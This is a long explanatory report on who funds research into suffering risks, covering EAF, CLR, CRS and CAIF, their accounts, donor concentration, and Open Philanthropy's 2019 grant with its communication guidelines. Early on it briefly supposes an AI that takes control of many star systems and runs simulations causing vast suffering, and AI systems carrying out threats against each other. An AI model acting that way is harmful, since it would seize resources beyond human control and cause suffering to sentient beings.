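# Who pays for research on suffering risks, and what dependence on a few funders has meant

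## Suffering risks, the organizations that work on them and how they are paid for

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Research on them grew up in the 2010s inside effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited money and time, and the field is still tiny. In its September 2022 profile *"S-risks"*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on the problem. Private donors pay for the main organizations, and most of the money that outsiders can trace has come from a few institutions.

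David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). By "significant" they mean significant relative to the future suffering that one should expect and could do something about. A catastrophe worse than every war in history might therefore not qualify if the future turns out to be very populous. They also separate s-risks from existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 to include both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They give the example of a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals, in which some event creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is miserable, so humanity has hardly lost its potential. But the event still counts as an s-risk, because the number of sufferers is about a million billion times the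 number of people now alive.

An artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues some goal with no concern for suffering might gain control of the resources of many star systems and run detailed simulations of the early Earth, including predators and parasites, for scientific purposes. Philosophers dispute whether simulated animals can feel pain, but if they can, the simulations would cause misery on an enormous scale that nobody wanted. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni calls this kind of harm incidental. He gives factory farming as a precedent, since the meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 and about 70 billion a year by 2020 as a by-product of making food. He also discusses "agential" s-risks, where someone inflicts suffering on purpose (out of cruelty, or to carry out a threat), and "natural" ones, such as wild-animal suffering on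 other planets that no one relieves.

People who hold suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special or overriding weight to preventing suffering, have the most direct reason to care about suffering risks (s-risks). Some of them would accept more suffering only in return for a much larger amount of good, while others think no amount of good could justify the worst kinds of suffering. For people in either group who also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, reducing s-risks is the top priority.

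The case for everyone else depends on a person's exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering, and on the ratio of happiness to suffering that the person expects in the future. Suppose a donor's exchange rate is 100 to 1 and she expects a ratio of 10 to 1. She then expects the future to be bad on balance, so helping humanity survive looks bad to her. A second donor with the same expectation and an exchange rate of 1 to 1 wants humanity to survive, but he also counts any suffering prevented as a gain. Althaus and Gloor compare work against extinction to buying more lottery tickets over possible futures, and work against s-risks, which both donors can support, to removing the worst tickets.

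The second donor may still have reason to fund other work first. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists put the expected ratio at a million to one, an estimate Althaus and Gloor consider badly overconfident. Donors who accept it will usually think extinction is the more urgent problem, as will those who think the worst outcomes are very improbable. 80,000 Hours guessed that s-risks bad enough to be worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. Another argument for putting extinction first is that we are morally uncertain, and if humanity survives, it can keep reflecting and correct its priorities later. DiGiovanni replies that in many futures with s-risks, people with ordinary human values have already lost control, so nobody could make that correction. Donors who reject suffering-focused ethics can therefore have a reason to support some of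 this work, more so because the field is neglected, but few of them will have reason to make it their first choice.

### The organizations

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a Swiss charity, with affiliates in Germany and the United States, that ran projects to reduce suffering. It housed the main s-risk research group until the end of 2021 and ceased operations in 2025. EAF also ran other projects, including Raising for Effective Giving, which raised donations for other charities, so its total income is a poor measure of how much donors gave to s-risk research.

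That research group is now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity called the Foundational Research Institute until 2020. It concentrates on s-risks that could arise from advanced AI, makes grants to outside researchers and organizes events for people entering the field. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, lists 17 employees in 2024, which makes CLR a large part of the field. The entry also lists "Effective Altruism Foundation" among the previous names of the British charity, which was registered in July 2021, and this can mislead anyone searching grant databases.

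Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. CRS researches suffering-focused ethics and practical priorities. It states its aim the most plainly of the four, calling the avoidance of s-risks its "main priority" for the long-term future on its *About us* page. Baumann has also been a trustee of CLR since December 2021, which suggests how small the field is.

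The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) funds research into how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Its founding money came from a grantmaker that also supports CLR, but its mission statement does not mention s-risks, and neither do the legal objects in the Charity Commission's *Governing document Cooperative AI Foundation*. If powerful AI systems threaten and retaliate against each other, someone may carry out a threat to cause suffering, so research that makes such conflicts rarer could also reduce s-risks. Many people who have never heard of s-risks would support the same research because they want safe and useful AI. CAIF's work is therefore related to s-risks, but counting its whole budget as "s-risk funding" would overstate the total.

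An organization's legal objects are not enough to determine whether it belongs in the field. Those of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) refer to education about emerging technologies but not to suffering, although its researchers have written about s-risks for a decade. CLR's appeals to donors have changed. An earlier donation page was headed *Support us to help reduce involuntary suffering*. The current page, *Donate*, asks for money for research on "worst-case risks from advanced AI".

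### How the money travels

Individual gifts are the simplest source. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists donors in its *Fundraiser 2020* (2020), including one named person who gave €4,995 and an anonymous one who gave €35. Institutional grants come from grantmaking organizations and tend to be far larger. One officer's or committee's decision can cover a recipient's costs for a year or more. CLR's *Transparency* lists four institutional donors alongside individual ones: Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss grantmaker; Open Philanthropy, the large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving; the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant rounds; and Community Foundation Ireland. Community foundations often manage money for private donors, and CLR does not name anyone behind the Irish one.

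Published totals rarely separate gifts from grants. British charities report both under "donations and legacies", which covers personal gifts, reclaimed tax and grants for general support, according to the glossary to the *Charity Annual Return 2025* (2025). Nearly all of CLR's income for 2024 appears on that one line of the public register, which doesn't show how many donors the money came from.

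A restricted fund is money that a charity may spend only on the purpose for which the donor gave it. The CLR Fund is restricted to grants for outside researchers, so CLR cannot use it to pay its own staff researchers, even when its general account runs low.

The distinction matters for runway, the number of months an organization can keep spending at its planned rate without new income. Suppose a charity has $900,000 in the bank, of which $300,000 is restricted to grants for outsiders, and budgets $100,000 a month for its own work alone. Its runway is six months rather than nine, because it can't spend the restricted money on its own work. Accountants use a related idea, reserves. *NEW CHARITIES SORP 2026*, by the accounting firm Cooper Parry, explains that under the British charity accounting rules for 2026, reserves are funds freely available to spend on any of the charity's purposes. If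 the same charity cuts its budget to $75,000 a month, its runway rises from six months to eight without any new income, so a longer runway may be a sign of spending cuts.

Many donors give through a pass-through, a charity that receives a gift and forwards it. They usually do so for tax reasons, because governments tend to give relief only for gifts to charities they recognize. Under CLR's earlier arrangements, a donor in Berlin gave through EAF, a donor in New York gave through Effective Ventures (the charity that then ran the Giving What We Can donation platform), and a donor in London could give to CLR directly. Today Giving What We Can processes most donations to CLR, while German and Swiss donors who give more than €20,000 can use another charity, Effektiv Spenden, and deduct the gift from their taxes. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) offers something similar on a smaller scale.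 Its *Transparency* tells large donors that CRS may be able to arrange tax relief "through an intermediary", which it does not name.

When a charity passes a gift on to another organization, how the gift appears in the public record depends on who controls the money. The Charities SORP, the British accounting rules for charities, has a separate module for funds that a charity receives as an agent. An agent with no say over where the money goes leaves it out of its own income. If the charity has the final say, it records the gift as income and then reports a grant of its own, so the original donor's name can disappear from the public record.

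### Measuring dependence

Funding concentration is the share of an organization's income that comes from its largest one, two or three original donors. The word "original" matters because a charity may pass on money from another donor. In an invented example, a research group receives $1,000,000 in a year, made up of $300,000 from charity A, $250,000 from charity B, $200,000 from charity C and 50 personal gifts of $5,000 each. Based on these payments alone, the largest funder supplies 30 percent of the group's income, and the group seems able to survive the loss of any one supporter.

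Suppose that A, B and C were all forwarding money from the same person, who used three charities for reasons of tax and convenience. The largest donor's share is then 75 percent. If that person loses interest or a fortune, all three grants end together and the group is left with $250,000. Anyone who had treated A, B and C as independent funders would have expected the loss of a single funder to remove at most $300,000.

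It is also possible to mistake many donors for one. A $200,000 transfer from a donation platform looks like one big funder but may combine gifts from 400 unconnected people. Tracing money to its source can therefore lower the measured concentration as well as raise it. For s-risk groups, mistaking one donor for several is the more serious error, because a few wealthy people and the bodies they finance supply so much of the money. For instance, Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*, a third-party database entry, lists SFF as the funder of a 2025 grant, but its notes give the source as Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. A measure of concentration should count Tallinn as the donor.

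Ties between people can also increase dependence. In charity accounts, a related party is a person or body connected to the charity by control or influence, and the charity must disclose its dealings with them. Under the 2026 rules, the term covers trustees, their close family, and entities that any of these people control or significantly influence, according to the accounting firm Kreston Reeves' *Reminding trustees of responsibilities for related parties*. (Accounts for years up to 2025 follow the previous edition.) Applying this test to CAIF takes judgement. One of its trustees, Jesse Clifton, is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, which provided CAIF's founding money. He was appointed in June 2025, according to the Charity Commission's register page *Trustees Cooperative AI Foundation*. A trustee's job at a funder does not by itself make the funder a related party, since an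 employee may have little influence over his employer. But it does give someone on the funder's payroll a vote on how the charity is run. Related-party notes are also sometimes the only public place where a charity states how much a particular donor gave.

### Funders and recipients by date

The grants and gifts below are the main ones that outsiders can date or at least attribute. The EA Forum's entry *Effective Altruism Foundation* lists Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds as funders of EAF, and its entry *Macroscopic Ventures* lists CLR and CAIF among that grantmaker's past recipients. The first entry gives the date July 2022 for Open Philanthropy's grants, which appears to be the date of a running total, since Open Philanthropy first made a grant to EAF in 2019. Effective Altruism Funds makes grants of its own, but in 2020 it also passed on gifts from American and British donors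 to CLR. An archived copy of the Cooperative AI Foundation website from 2021 gives the date of the first commitment to CAIF, and the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* names partners from well outside the s-risk circle (ARIA is a British government research agency).

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | EAF | EA Forum |
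| 2020 | Individuals, some anonymous | EAF, for CLR | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| 2021 | Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures | CAIF | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| By July 2022 | Effective Altruism Funds | EAF | EA Forum |
| 2025 | SFF, with money from Jaan Tallinn | CLR | Longterm Wiki |
| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, with support from Google.org | Outside researchers, through a joint fund with CAIF | Cooperative AI Foundation |
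| By October 2026 | Macroscopic Ventures; Community Foundation Ireland | CLR | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Undated | Individuals | CRS | Center for Reducing Suffering |

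## The first donors, 2013–2019

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew out of a Swiss student group that started around 2011, according to its appeal for 2023 funding. Two Swiss associations paid for its early work: GBS Switzerland, the local chapter of a German foundation, and Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH). EACH got tax-deductible status a little earlier, so some major early donors gave to it instead and it hired some of the staff. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), founded in July 2015, had replaced both associations by the end of that year.

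The research group, then called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), began in July 2013. It had no expenses that year because volunteers did all the work. In 2014 it spent $28,422, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's transparency page.

### The accounts year by year

The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) accounts mix research with animal advocacy, poverty work, fundraising and a large volume of donations passed on to other charities. The table below separates out the research as far as possible. Most of the figures up to 2015 come from EAF's transparency page, which combines the two associations' figures and, for 2015, excludes the 295,509 Swiss francs (CHF) they transferred to EAF, to avoid double counting. The Foundational Research Institute's (FRI's) spending for 2016 is from its *Annual Financial Statement 2016*. The 2017 staff count is from EAF's *Annual Review 2017*,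 the reserves and 2018 budget are from EAF's plans for 2018, and the last row is from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Profit and Loss 2019*. EAF treated a franc as worth about a dollar.

| Year | S-risk research | EAF or its predecessors as a whole | Do the accounts separate the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Nothing | About 70% of spending went to other charities | Yes |
| 2014 | $28,422 in FRI's figures, CHF 29,204 in the associations' | CHF 795,369 | Roughly: the associations' research line also covers a blog |
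| 2015 | CHF 72,261 | CHF 1,119,338 | Yes |
| 2016 | CHF 245,154 | CHF 1,438,566 (income of EAF's four projects) | Yes |
| 2017 | CHF 417,281 in reserve late in the year | 18.5 full-time-equivalent staff | Yes, for the last time |
| 2018 | CHF 318,188 (budget) | CHF 953,679 (budget) | No |
| 2019 | Probably most of the core's spending | CHF 1,296,469 (EAF's core) | Only in part |

Grants to outside charities made up 62 percent of the associations' spending in 2014 and 65 percent in 2015. Donors could name the charities they wanted to support, and the board reported in 2014 that it had followed every such wish, so this money was not really available for research. Research made up about 10 percent of the remaining spending in 2014 and 18 percent in 2015.

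FRI's spending more than tripled in 2016, and its income grew even faster. It took in CHF 565,148 and spent CHF 245,154, with about half of the spending going to staff. More than half of the year's income went into reserves. Unless most of the donations arrived in the last weeks of the year, a shortage of money can't have kept the group small.

Most of that income reached FRI because EAF's board sent it there. Donors gave EAF CHF 877,918 without conditions in 2016, and the board allocated half of it to FRI. Donors gave another CHF 372,375 for particular projects, but only 14 percent of this was for FRI. The poker fundraising project and Sentience Politics, which campaigned for animals, each got 36 percent. The board considered donors' preferences when it divided the unconditional money, so some of those donors presumably wanted FRI to have it. But the board also used its own judgement of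 which projects were most effective. Its president, Lukas Gloor, and another member, David Althaus, wrote the 2016 article defining s-risks.

Even gifts for other projects could free up money for the research. The poker project received CHF 134,621 in earmarked donations in 2016, and the board added CHF 69,073 from the unconditional pool. If donors had earmarked another CHF 50,000 for poker fundraising, the board could have cut its contribution by the same amount and given that money to FRI. EAF warned donors about this the following year, although it thought earmarking would still often make a difference.

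In 2018, EAF stopped recording expenses by project, saying that its work had become much more integrated, and included FRI's finances in what it called "EAF core". The 2019 accounts do not separate spending on researchers from spending on staff who still raised funds for other charities. Part of the apparent growth since 2016 therefore probably reflects the bookkeeping change, because the same accounts now include costs that once belonged to other projects.

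The 2019 figure also includes CHF 276,928 in grants and scholarships, some of it from the EAF Fund for outside researchers. That leaves about CHF 1.02 million for EAF's own operations. Travel and accommodation cost CHF 176,368, in a year when EAF held three research workshops in Germany, California and England. The core ended the year with a loss of CHF 225,899.

### Pledges and well-paid jobs

Almost all the early money came from individuals. In 2013 their donations made up 93 percent of income, and membership fees made up the rest. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) said that most of its funding came from supporters who had pledged a percentage of their income to effective charities, and that it received no significant contributions from institutions. These statements appear in *ANBI Information*, an undated page for Dutch tax purposes from the years when EAF worked out of Basel and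 Berlin.

A pledge of this kind is a promise to give away a fixed share of one's earnings every year, which makes a charity's income easier to predict. But someone who earns $60,000 and pledges 10 percent gives only $6,000 a year. It would take about 154 such people, all giving only to EAF, to cover its 2019 budget of $925,000.

Some people in the movement therefore took well-paid jobs in order to donate more, a practice known as earning to give. Brian Tomasik, who co-founded FRI in 2013, had worked as a software engineer at Microsoft since 2009, and the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* credits him with the first explicit argument for earning to give. This does not show that his salary paid for FRI. EAF later valued a staff member's time at $250,000 a year, its crude estimate for "a very well-paid earning to give opportunity". On that estimate, one such donor is worth more than 40 of the people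 in the example above.

EAF also tried to influence people's careers. To track its work on reducing s-risks, it planned to record changes in people's career plans, such as earning to give for s-risk work. It held more than 80 coaching sessions in 2018 and made a preliminary estimate that the resulting changes in career plans were worth at least $400,000 in donations to EAF. This figure is separate from the donations EAF had actually received.

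The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reported in its plans for 2019 that, by the end of 2018, a very small number of donors supplied 80 percent of its funding. This is compatible with the claim about pledges, because a few of the people who had pledged may have been rich. Even if EAF also had hundreds of modest supporters, as its reliance on income pledges might suggest, together they could have provided at most a fifth of its money.

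EAF had some protection because it held $1.4 million in reserves, enough to cover 18 months of expenses. If its income had matched its budget and all of the main donors had left at once, the remaining donors would have given $185,000 a year against costs of $925,000. The reserves would have covered the gap for almost two years.

The main donors are harder to identify. FRI's statement for 2016 describes EAF's funders only as "private donors". The large donors named in EAF's review of 2017 are poker players, whose gifts EAF counted as money raised for other charities. Pledges later became less prominent in the organization's description of itself. An older version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's transparency page listed supporters with income pledges first among its sources of funding, but the October 2026 version mentions individual donors but not pledges.

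### Raising for Effective Giving

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) collected money from professional poker players for charities it recommended. EAF ran REG from 2014, and the players Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov were among REG's co-founders. Staff sought out high-stakes players in person and invited them to exclusive events. Some players wore a REG patch at the final table of the World Series of Poker. In 2017 Boeree and Kurganov won a team event at the World Series and donated half of the $273,964 prize. Ben Pollak, who came third in that year's world championship, gave $105,000.

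REG also made agreements with poker companies. PokerStars donated about $230,000 in 2017 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, both of which studied risks from advanced AI. 888poker gave $90,000 to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommended, most of which worked on global health and poverty.

Most of the money came from a few large donors, which made the results uneven. For 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) credited REG with $5.16 million that poker players would not otherwise have given to such charities. Of this, $3.25 million came from a single December campaign, the Double Up Drive, in which wealthy donors matched other people's gifts. The campaign raised $5.4 million in total. In its report on its 2018 fundraising, EAF counted all of the matching money as its own achievement, because the matchers had learned about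 effective altruism through REG. It counted only about a fifth of the rest, because many of the other donors would have given anyway. These figures are EAF's estimates of its own influence, although it discounted them heavily.

About 34 percent of REG's total for 2018, roughly $1.75 million, went to charities concerned with the long-term future. That is more than five times what EAF had budgeted for FRI that year. None of it counts as income for FRI, because EAF included only gifts to other charities in these totals. MIRI's work might reduce s-risks as a side effect, since an AI system that people can control is less likely to cause suffering that nobody wanted. But MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in a testimonial for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), published in its appeal for 2023, that nobody else was even trying to do CLR's job.

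None of REG's headline millions went directly to FRI, but some poker money may have reached s-risk research indirectly. When EAF revised REG's totals for 2014 and 2015, it removed donations to REG or EAF itself, so it had evidently counted some at first. Any given without conditions would have gone into the same pool from which the board later supported FRI. EAF's report doesn't give the size of these donations, so the indirect contribution is unknown.

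EAF concluded in 2017 that extra work by REG in the poker world no longer brought in much more money, and its attempts to copy REG's model in fantasy sports, e-sports and finance had failed.

### Keeping only the research

CLR narrowed its work to research gradually. In its own history, which it calls simplified, it pursued many projects before 2019 and then focused exclusively on research. Sentience Politics split off in 2017, and its research arm became the separate Sentience Institute with a $60,000 grant from EAF. In December 2018, EAF announced that it was handing most of its community building in German-speaking countries to other groups. Its project on wild-animal suffering became part of an independent charity in January 2019. EAF's plans for 2020 still included REG, which it would maintain without expanding, and the service that passed on tax-deductible donations, which it was looking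 for another organization to take over.

EAF said that few people were studying worst-case risks from AI, and it thought it was better placed to study them than to raise money. It also believed that lack of funding had become less of an obstacle, both for effective altruism generally and for itself. Finally, it had learned that its old way of fundraising did not suit what it now wanted to fund, such as individual scholars and little-known research groups.

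The service for passing on donations was easy to give up on EAF's own numbers. It handled 5,867 donations worth about $2.5 million in 2018, but most donors would have given something without it. EAF estimated how much with the formula

C = A × √(1 − t),

where A is what donors gave, t is the tax rate on the last part of their income, and C is what they would have given without a deduction. The formula assumes that donors respond to a higher "price" of giving by cutting their gifts in proportion. For a German donor with a tax rate of 33 percent, C is about 82 percent of A, so EAF credited itself with 18 cents of each euro. The total came to $385,609. After subtracting costs of $102,758 and $225,000 for what the staff could have donated in lucrative jobs, EAF was left with a net benefit of $57,851.

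REG, by contrast, had a net benefit of about $4.9 million by the same method. EAF still limited it because the project was hard to expand and, above all, because raising money for others did not directly serve EAF's main priority. That makes sense if a small amount of s-risk research is worth more than millions of dollars for global health, animal welfare and other work on the long-term future, but most donors would have found that comparison hard to accept.

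The plans also predate EAF's first grant from Open Philanthropy, in July 2019, so the grant alone cannot explain the decision to narrow.

### What was left for ordinary donors

Before the change, a donor who cared about poverty or animals could support EAF without having an opinion about s-risks. The earmarked gifts of 2016 suggest that many did, since 86 percent of that money was for projects other than FRI. Those gifts cover only one year and were less than a third of donations, but they are the best evidence in the accounts of which projects donors preferred. EAF later stopped, spun off or froze nearly all the projects these donors had chosen. From the end of 2018 it also refused new earmarks, with possible exceptions for large donations.

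EAF judged its remaining cause, s-risks from AI, "particularly ill-suited for fundraising outside of the EA community". In 2018 it spent about 100 hours looking for donors in the blockchain community and another 100 among wealthy Germans, but neither effort produced a major donation. In a reply to a reader of its plans for 2019, EAF also reported criticism that its research seemed too long and broad, and might strike people as absurd before they had considered it.

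EAF wanted to diversify its support because it relied on so few donors, but under those plans it would give up the activities through which it met new ones. Thousands of people used its donation service each year, and it had supported 32 local groups in German-speaking countries. Handing these over saved staff time, but it also meant that future supporters would mostly have to come from the part of effective altruism that already took s-risks seriously.

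At the end of 2019, EAF asked for donations only from people who wanted to improve the long-term future, had a particular reason to prioritize s-risks, and found EAF's strategy sound. Their reason might be sympathy for suffering-focused ethics or a belief that the work was neglected. Finding the strategy sound might mean giving transformative AI at least a 5 to 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. EAF recommended that everyone else give to a donor lottery or to Effective Altruism Funds. A year earlier, it had told undecided donors that its improved finances were a reason to give elsewhere.

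It is less clear whether small donors left, because the 2019 accounts list CHF 826,823 in unrestricted donations on a single line, without separating large and small gifts. EAF did not appear to need small gifts urgently. In November 2019 it had 15 months of reserves and was asking for only $185,000 to bring them up to 18 months, with a more ambitious target of $700,000. But its costs were rising as its potential audience shrank. The 2020 budget was $994,000 for 7.4 full-time-equivalent staff, compared with $925,000 for 12 the year before, because EAF had moved from free office space in Berlin to London.

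## Open Philanthropy's grant of 2019 and what followed

In July 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) received its first grant from Open Philanthropy: $1,000,000 over two years for "some aspects of its research and general operations". Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations*, lists Nick Beckstead and Claire Zabel as the grant's investigators, the staff who examined the case for it. The money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, published its own description of the grant.

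Spread evenly, the grant came to $500,000 a year. Torges and Vollmer's *Our plans for 2019* gives EAF's budget for that year as $925,000, and the 2020 budget was slightly higher, so one funder covered about half of EAF's planned costs. The payments may not have been even, but EAF received less than a million dollars in unrestricted donations from all sources in 2019, so the full grant can't have arrived as unrestricted money that year.

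Losing the grant would have cost EAF half its budget, but the sum was small for Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, put its grants for 2019 at more than $200 million, and $500,000 is a quarter of one percent of $200 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organization in the movement, got $1,755,921 in September 2019 alone, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received a grant from Open Philanthropy in February 2019 and later got another $7,703,750.

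### The funder's stated reasons

On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy said that it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought that work so speculative and so focused on suffering needed careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", although it felt entirely positive about some projects, which it did not name. EAF staff reviewed the page before publication.

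Open Philanthropy's stated worry was about communication. Nothing on the page suggests that it thought s-risks were too unlikely to matter or that EAF's researchers were weak. It did not specify the harm it feared, but the guidelines EAF wrote the same year suggest that it may have worried readers would conclude that the future will be terrible and that human extinction would be an improvement.

A "major purpose" of the grant was to encourage EAF, and Open Philanthropy's other grantees in the field, to put more emphasis on objectives that people with different values share. Research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out threats against one another would serve such an objective, but an essay arguing that the future will contain more suffering than happiness would not, because it gives people who hope for a vast and happy future nothing to work towards.

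Open Philanthropy filed the grant under its work on growing and supporting the effective altruism community, although most of EAF's research was about AI. That category fits the grant's stated purpose of bringing two parts of the movement closer together, but it may also just reflect that Beckstead, who handled the grant, was the program officer for effective altruism. It is therefore weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of the research. Good Ventures also lists the grant under "Effective Altruism." Its shorter description keeps the sentence about shared objectives but omits the one about the funder's ambivalence.

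EAF's annual update, *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, describes the grant as support for research, general operations and grantmaking. The grant page does not mention grantmaking. EAF was not short of money for grants. In 2019 its fund for outside researchers made six grants worth $221,306 and had $600,000 left, partly because EAF had failed to fill a post for a grantmaking analyst.

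### The communication guidelines

Around the time of the grant, EAF also adopted guidelines for writing about the long-term future. It had been moving in this direction for some years. Until 2018, people working on s-risks had collaborated little with those working on existential risks, and EAF thought its research got less attention as a result. After asking others in the movement for feedback, it had decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway.

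Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, worried about people who believe that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should do whatever they think best even if nearly everyone else objects, and that they should act on their ideas literally. Such a person might try to cause human extinction, or obstruct people trying to prevent it. EAF already argued against acting alone in this way, and it regarded taking ideas seriously as a core part of effective altruism, so the remaining option was to promote pessimism about the future less.

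The guidelines therefore recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They asked authors who still wanted to discuss the deeper questions to go beyond academic norms and include some of the best arguments against their own position, and to give context for any graphic description of suffering. EAF encouraged people to apply the guidelines to blogs, talks, books and scholarly articles, but said researchers could still circulate riskier material privately. It also told authors to choose honesty over cooperation where the two conflicted.

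Beckstead wrote a counterpart for organizations concerned mainly with extinction, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019). It asked writers to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a very bad future. It also asked them to state assumptions that people with suffering-focused views might reject, such as the assumption that future lives will be good on average, and to mention ways of reducing astronomical harms when the audience was receptive, which was especially important to EAF. Open Philanthropy endorsed the document as an organization. 80,000 Hours, MIRI and several well-known philosophers also endorsed it.

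One reader of EAF's plans for 2020 thought the exchange was lopsided. People who give happiness and suffering equal weight already regard s-risks as bad, so they can easily mention these risks, but authors with suffering-focused views had to help make the case against their own ethics. EAF replied that the two documents were fairly similar, and that balanced arguments would win over more people in the movement. The reader was at least partly right about the texts. Beckstead asked authors to state the assumptions that others might dispute, which is less demanding than including strong arguments against their own views.

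EAF also got benefits other than money. In a July 2019 message that the philosopher Knutsson (2019) later published, EAF's co-director Stefan Torges wrote that EAF had been able to comment on important articles by 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Beckstead had also invited people to a workshop that EAF held near San Francisco in May. It drew 21 researchers, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI, the kind of audience EAF had wanted for years.

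### Conditions and hopes

The published terms of the grant contain no condition about the guidelines. Open Philanthropy stated what the money was for and what it wanted to "encourage and support", which expresses a hope. That leaves the question of whether there was also a private understanding.

Simon Knutsson, who had worked as a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, EAF's research group, thought there might have been. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines. In the autumn of 2019 he asked both organizations about this. By Knutsson's account, Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to the grant page. He writes in a separate post that Torges first said he could not share more information, and then said that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the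 issue. The organizations might have refused because they had something to hide, or simply because they did not want to argue with a critic. Knutsson also had a stake in the matter, because Torges had asked him to consider changing the title or abstract of his paper *The World Destruction Argument* after a journal had accepted it.

EAF's own documents provide better evidence of a connection. EAF first wrote its guidelines in March 2019, Beckstead last updated his on July 3, and the grant followed the same month. Beckstead was therefore working with EAF on how it should communicate while he was very likely also assessing it for a grant. Vollmer and colleagues credit him with a list of examples of unacceptable violence in EAF's text. This does not show that he wrote the advice about pessimism, although Knutsson gathered that he was involved in that part. The guidelines list "increased access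 to large donors" among the expected benefits. In December, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

On the other hand, EAF told a reader that it would reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, when the grant would have about six months left to run, and might, in the worst case, discontinue them. An organization bound to keep the guidelines would have been unlikely to write that in public. The review slipped by a few months, according to *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, which EAF's research group published under its new name, CLR.

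Before Open Philanthropy made its 2019 grant, it was worried about how EAF communicated, and EAF changed its approach. The change very likely made the grant easier to approve, but it probably wasn't a condition of the grant, and no document shows that Open Philanthropy required it.

The guidelines may have been stricter for people who depended on EAF's money. EAF's text only "encourages" authors to follow them, but Knutsson understood from Torges that they were binding on anyone EAF employed or funded. He also reports being told, in essence, that he could probably get future funding if he followed them. If he is right, the funder's stated hope became a condition for the people EAF paid. EAF later conceded that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

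### Later grants

CLR's spending soon outgrew the grant, whose $500,000 a year would have covered only 27 percent of the $1,830,000 budget for 2021. CLR's reserves fell from $1,305,000 in November 2019 to $950,000 in October 2020, enough for about six and a half months at the new rate of spending. CLR reported commitments from another funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), but did not mention a renewal by Open Philanthropy.

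Open Philanthropy later gave EAF more money for other purposes. The information on these grants in the table below comes from Longterm Wiki's third-party copy of the funder's database. *Effective Altruism Foundation — European Policy Research* covers the 2020 grant, and separate entries cover those from January and April 2022.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Counts as s-risk funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
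| July 2019 | $1,000,000 | Research and general operations | Yes, at most in full |
| April 2020 | $15,358 | Research on development aid policy in Europe | No |
| January 2022 | $697,268 | Research and advocacy on development aid policy in Europe | No |
| April 2022 | $200,000 | Research and advocacy on biosecurity policy in Europe | No |

These four grants add up to $1,912,626. The January 2022 entry also mentions support in October 2020 but gives no amount. Anyone who searches for EAF's name and treats the total as money for s-risk research will therefore get almost twice the actual amount.

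EAF's other work helps explain the development aid grants. A ballot initiative it launched in Zurich had led the city to raise its aid budget from $3 million to $8 million a year and to allocate the money based on evidence of effectiveness. In addition, the main s-risk research group was no longer part of EAF by 2022.

Even the 2019 grant gives only an upper limit on how much money reached s-risk research. Some of the money was for general operations, and EAF was still raising money from poker players and passing on tax-deductible gifts to other charities. The staff who kept the accounts and ran the office presumably worked on those projects too.

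Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), does not appear to have made another grant for s-risk research under either name. CLR's website still lists Open Philanthropy as an institutional donor, but the 2019 grant is enough to explain that. Smaller or indirect support is harder to rule out, because the database holds more than 2,600 grants and a researcher who studies conflict between AI systems could have received one under a broader heading such as AI safety.

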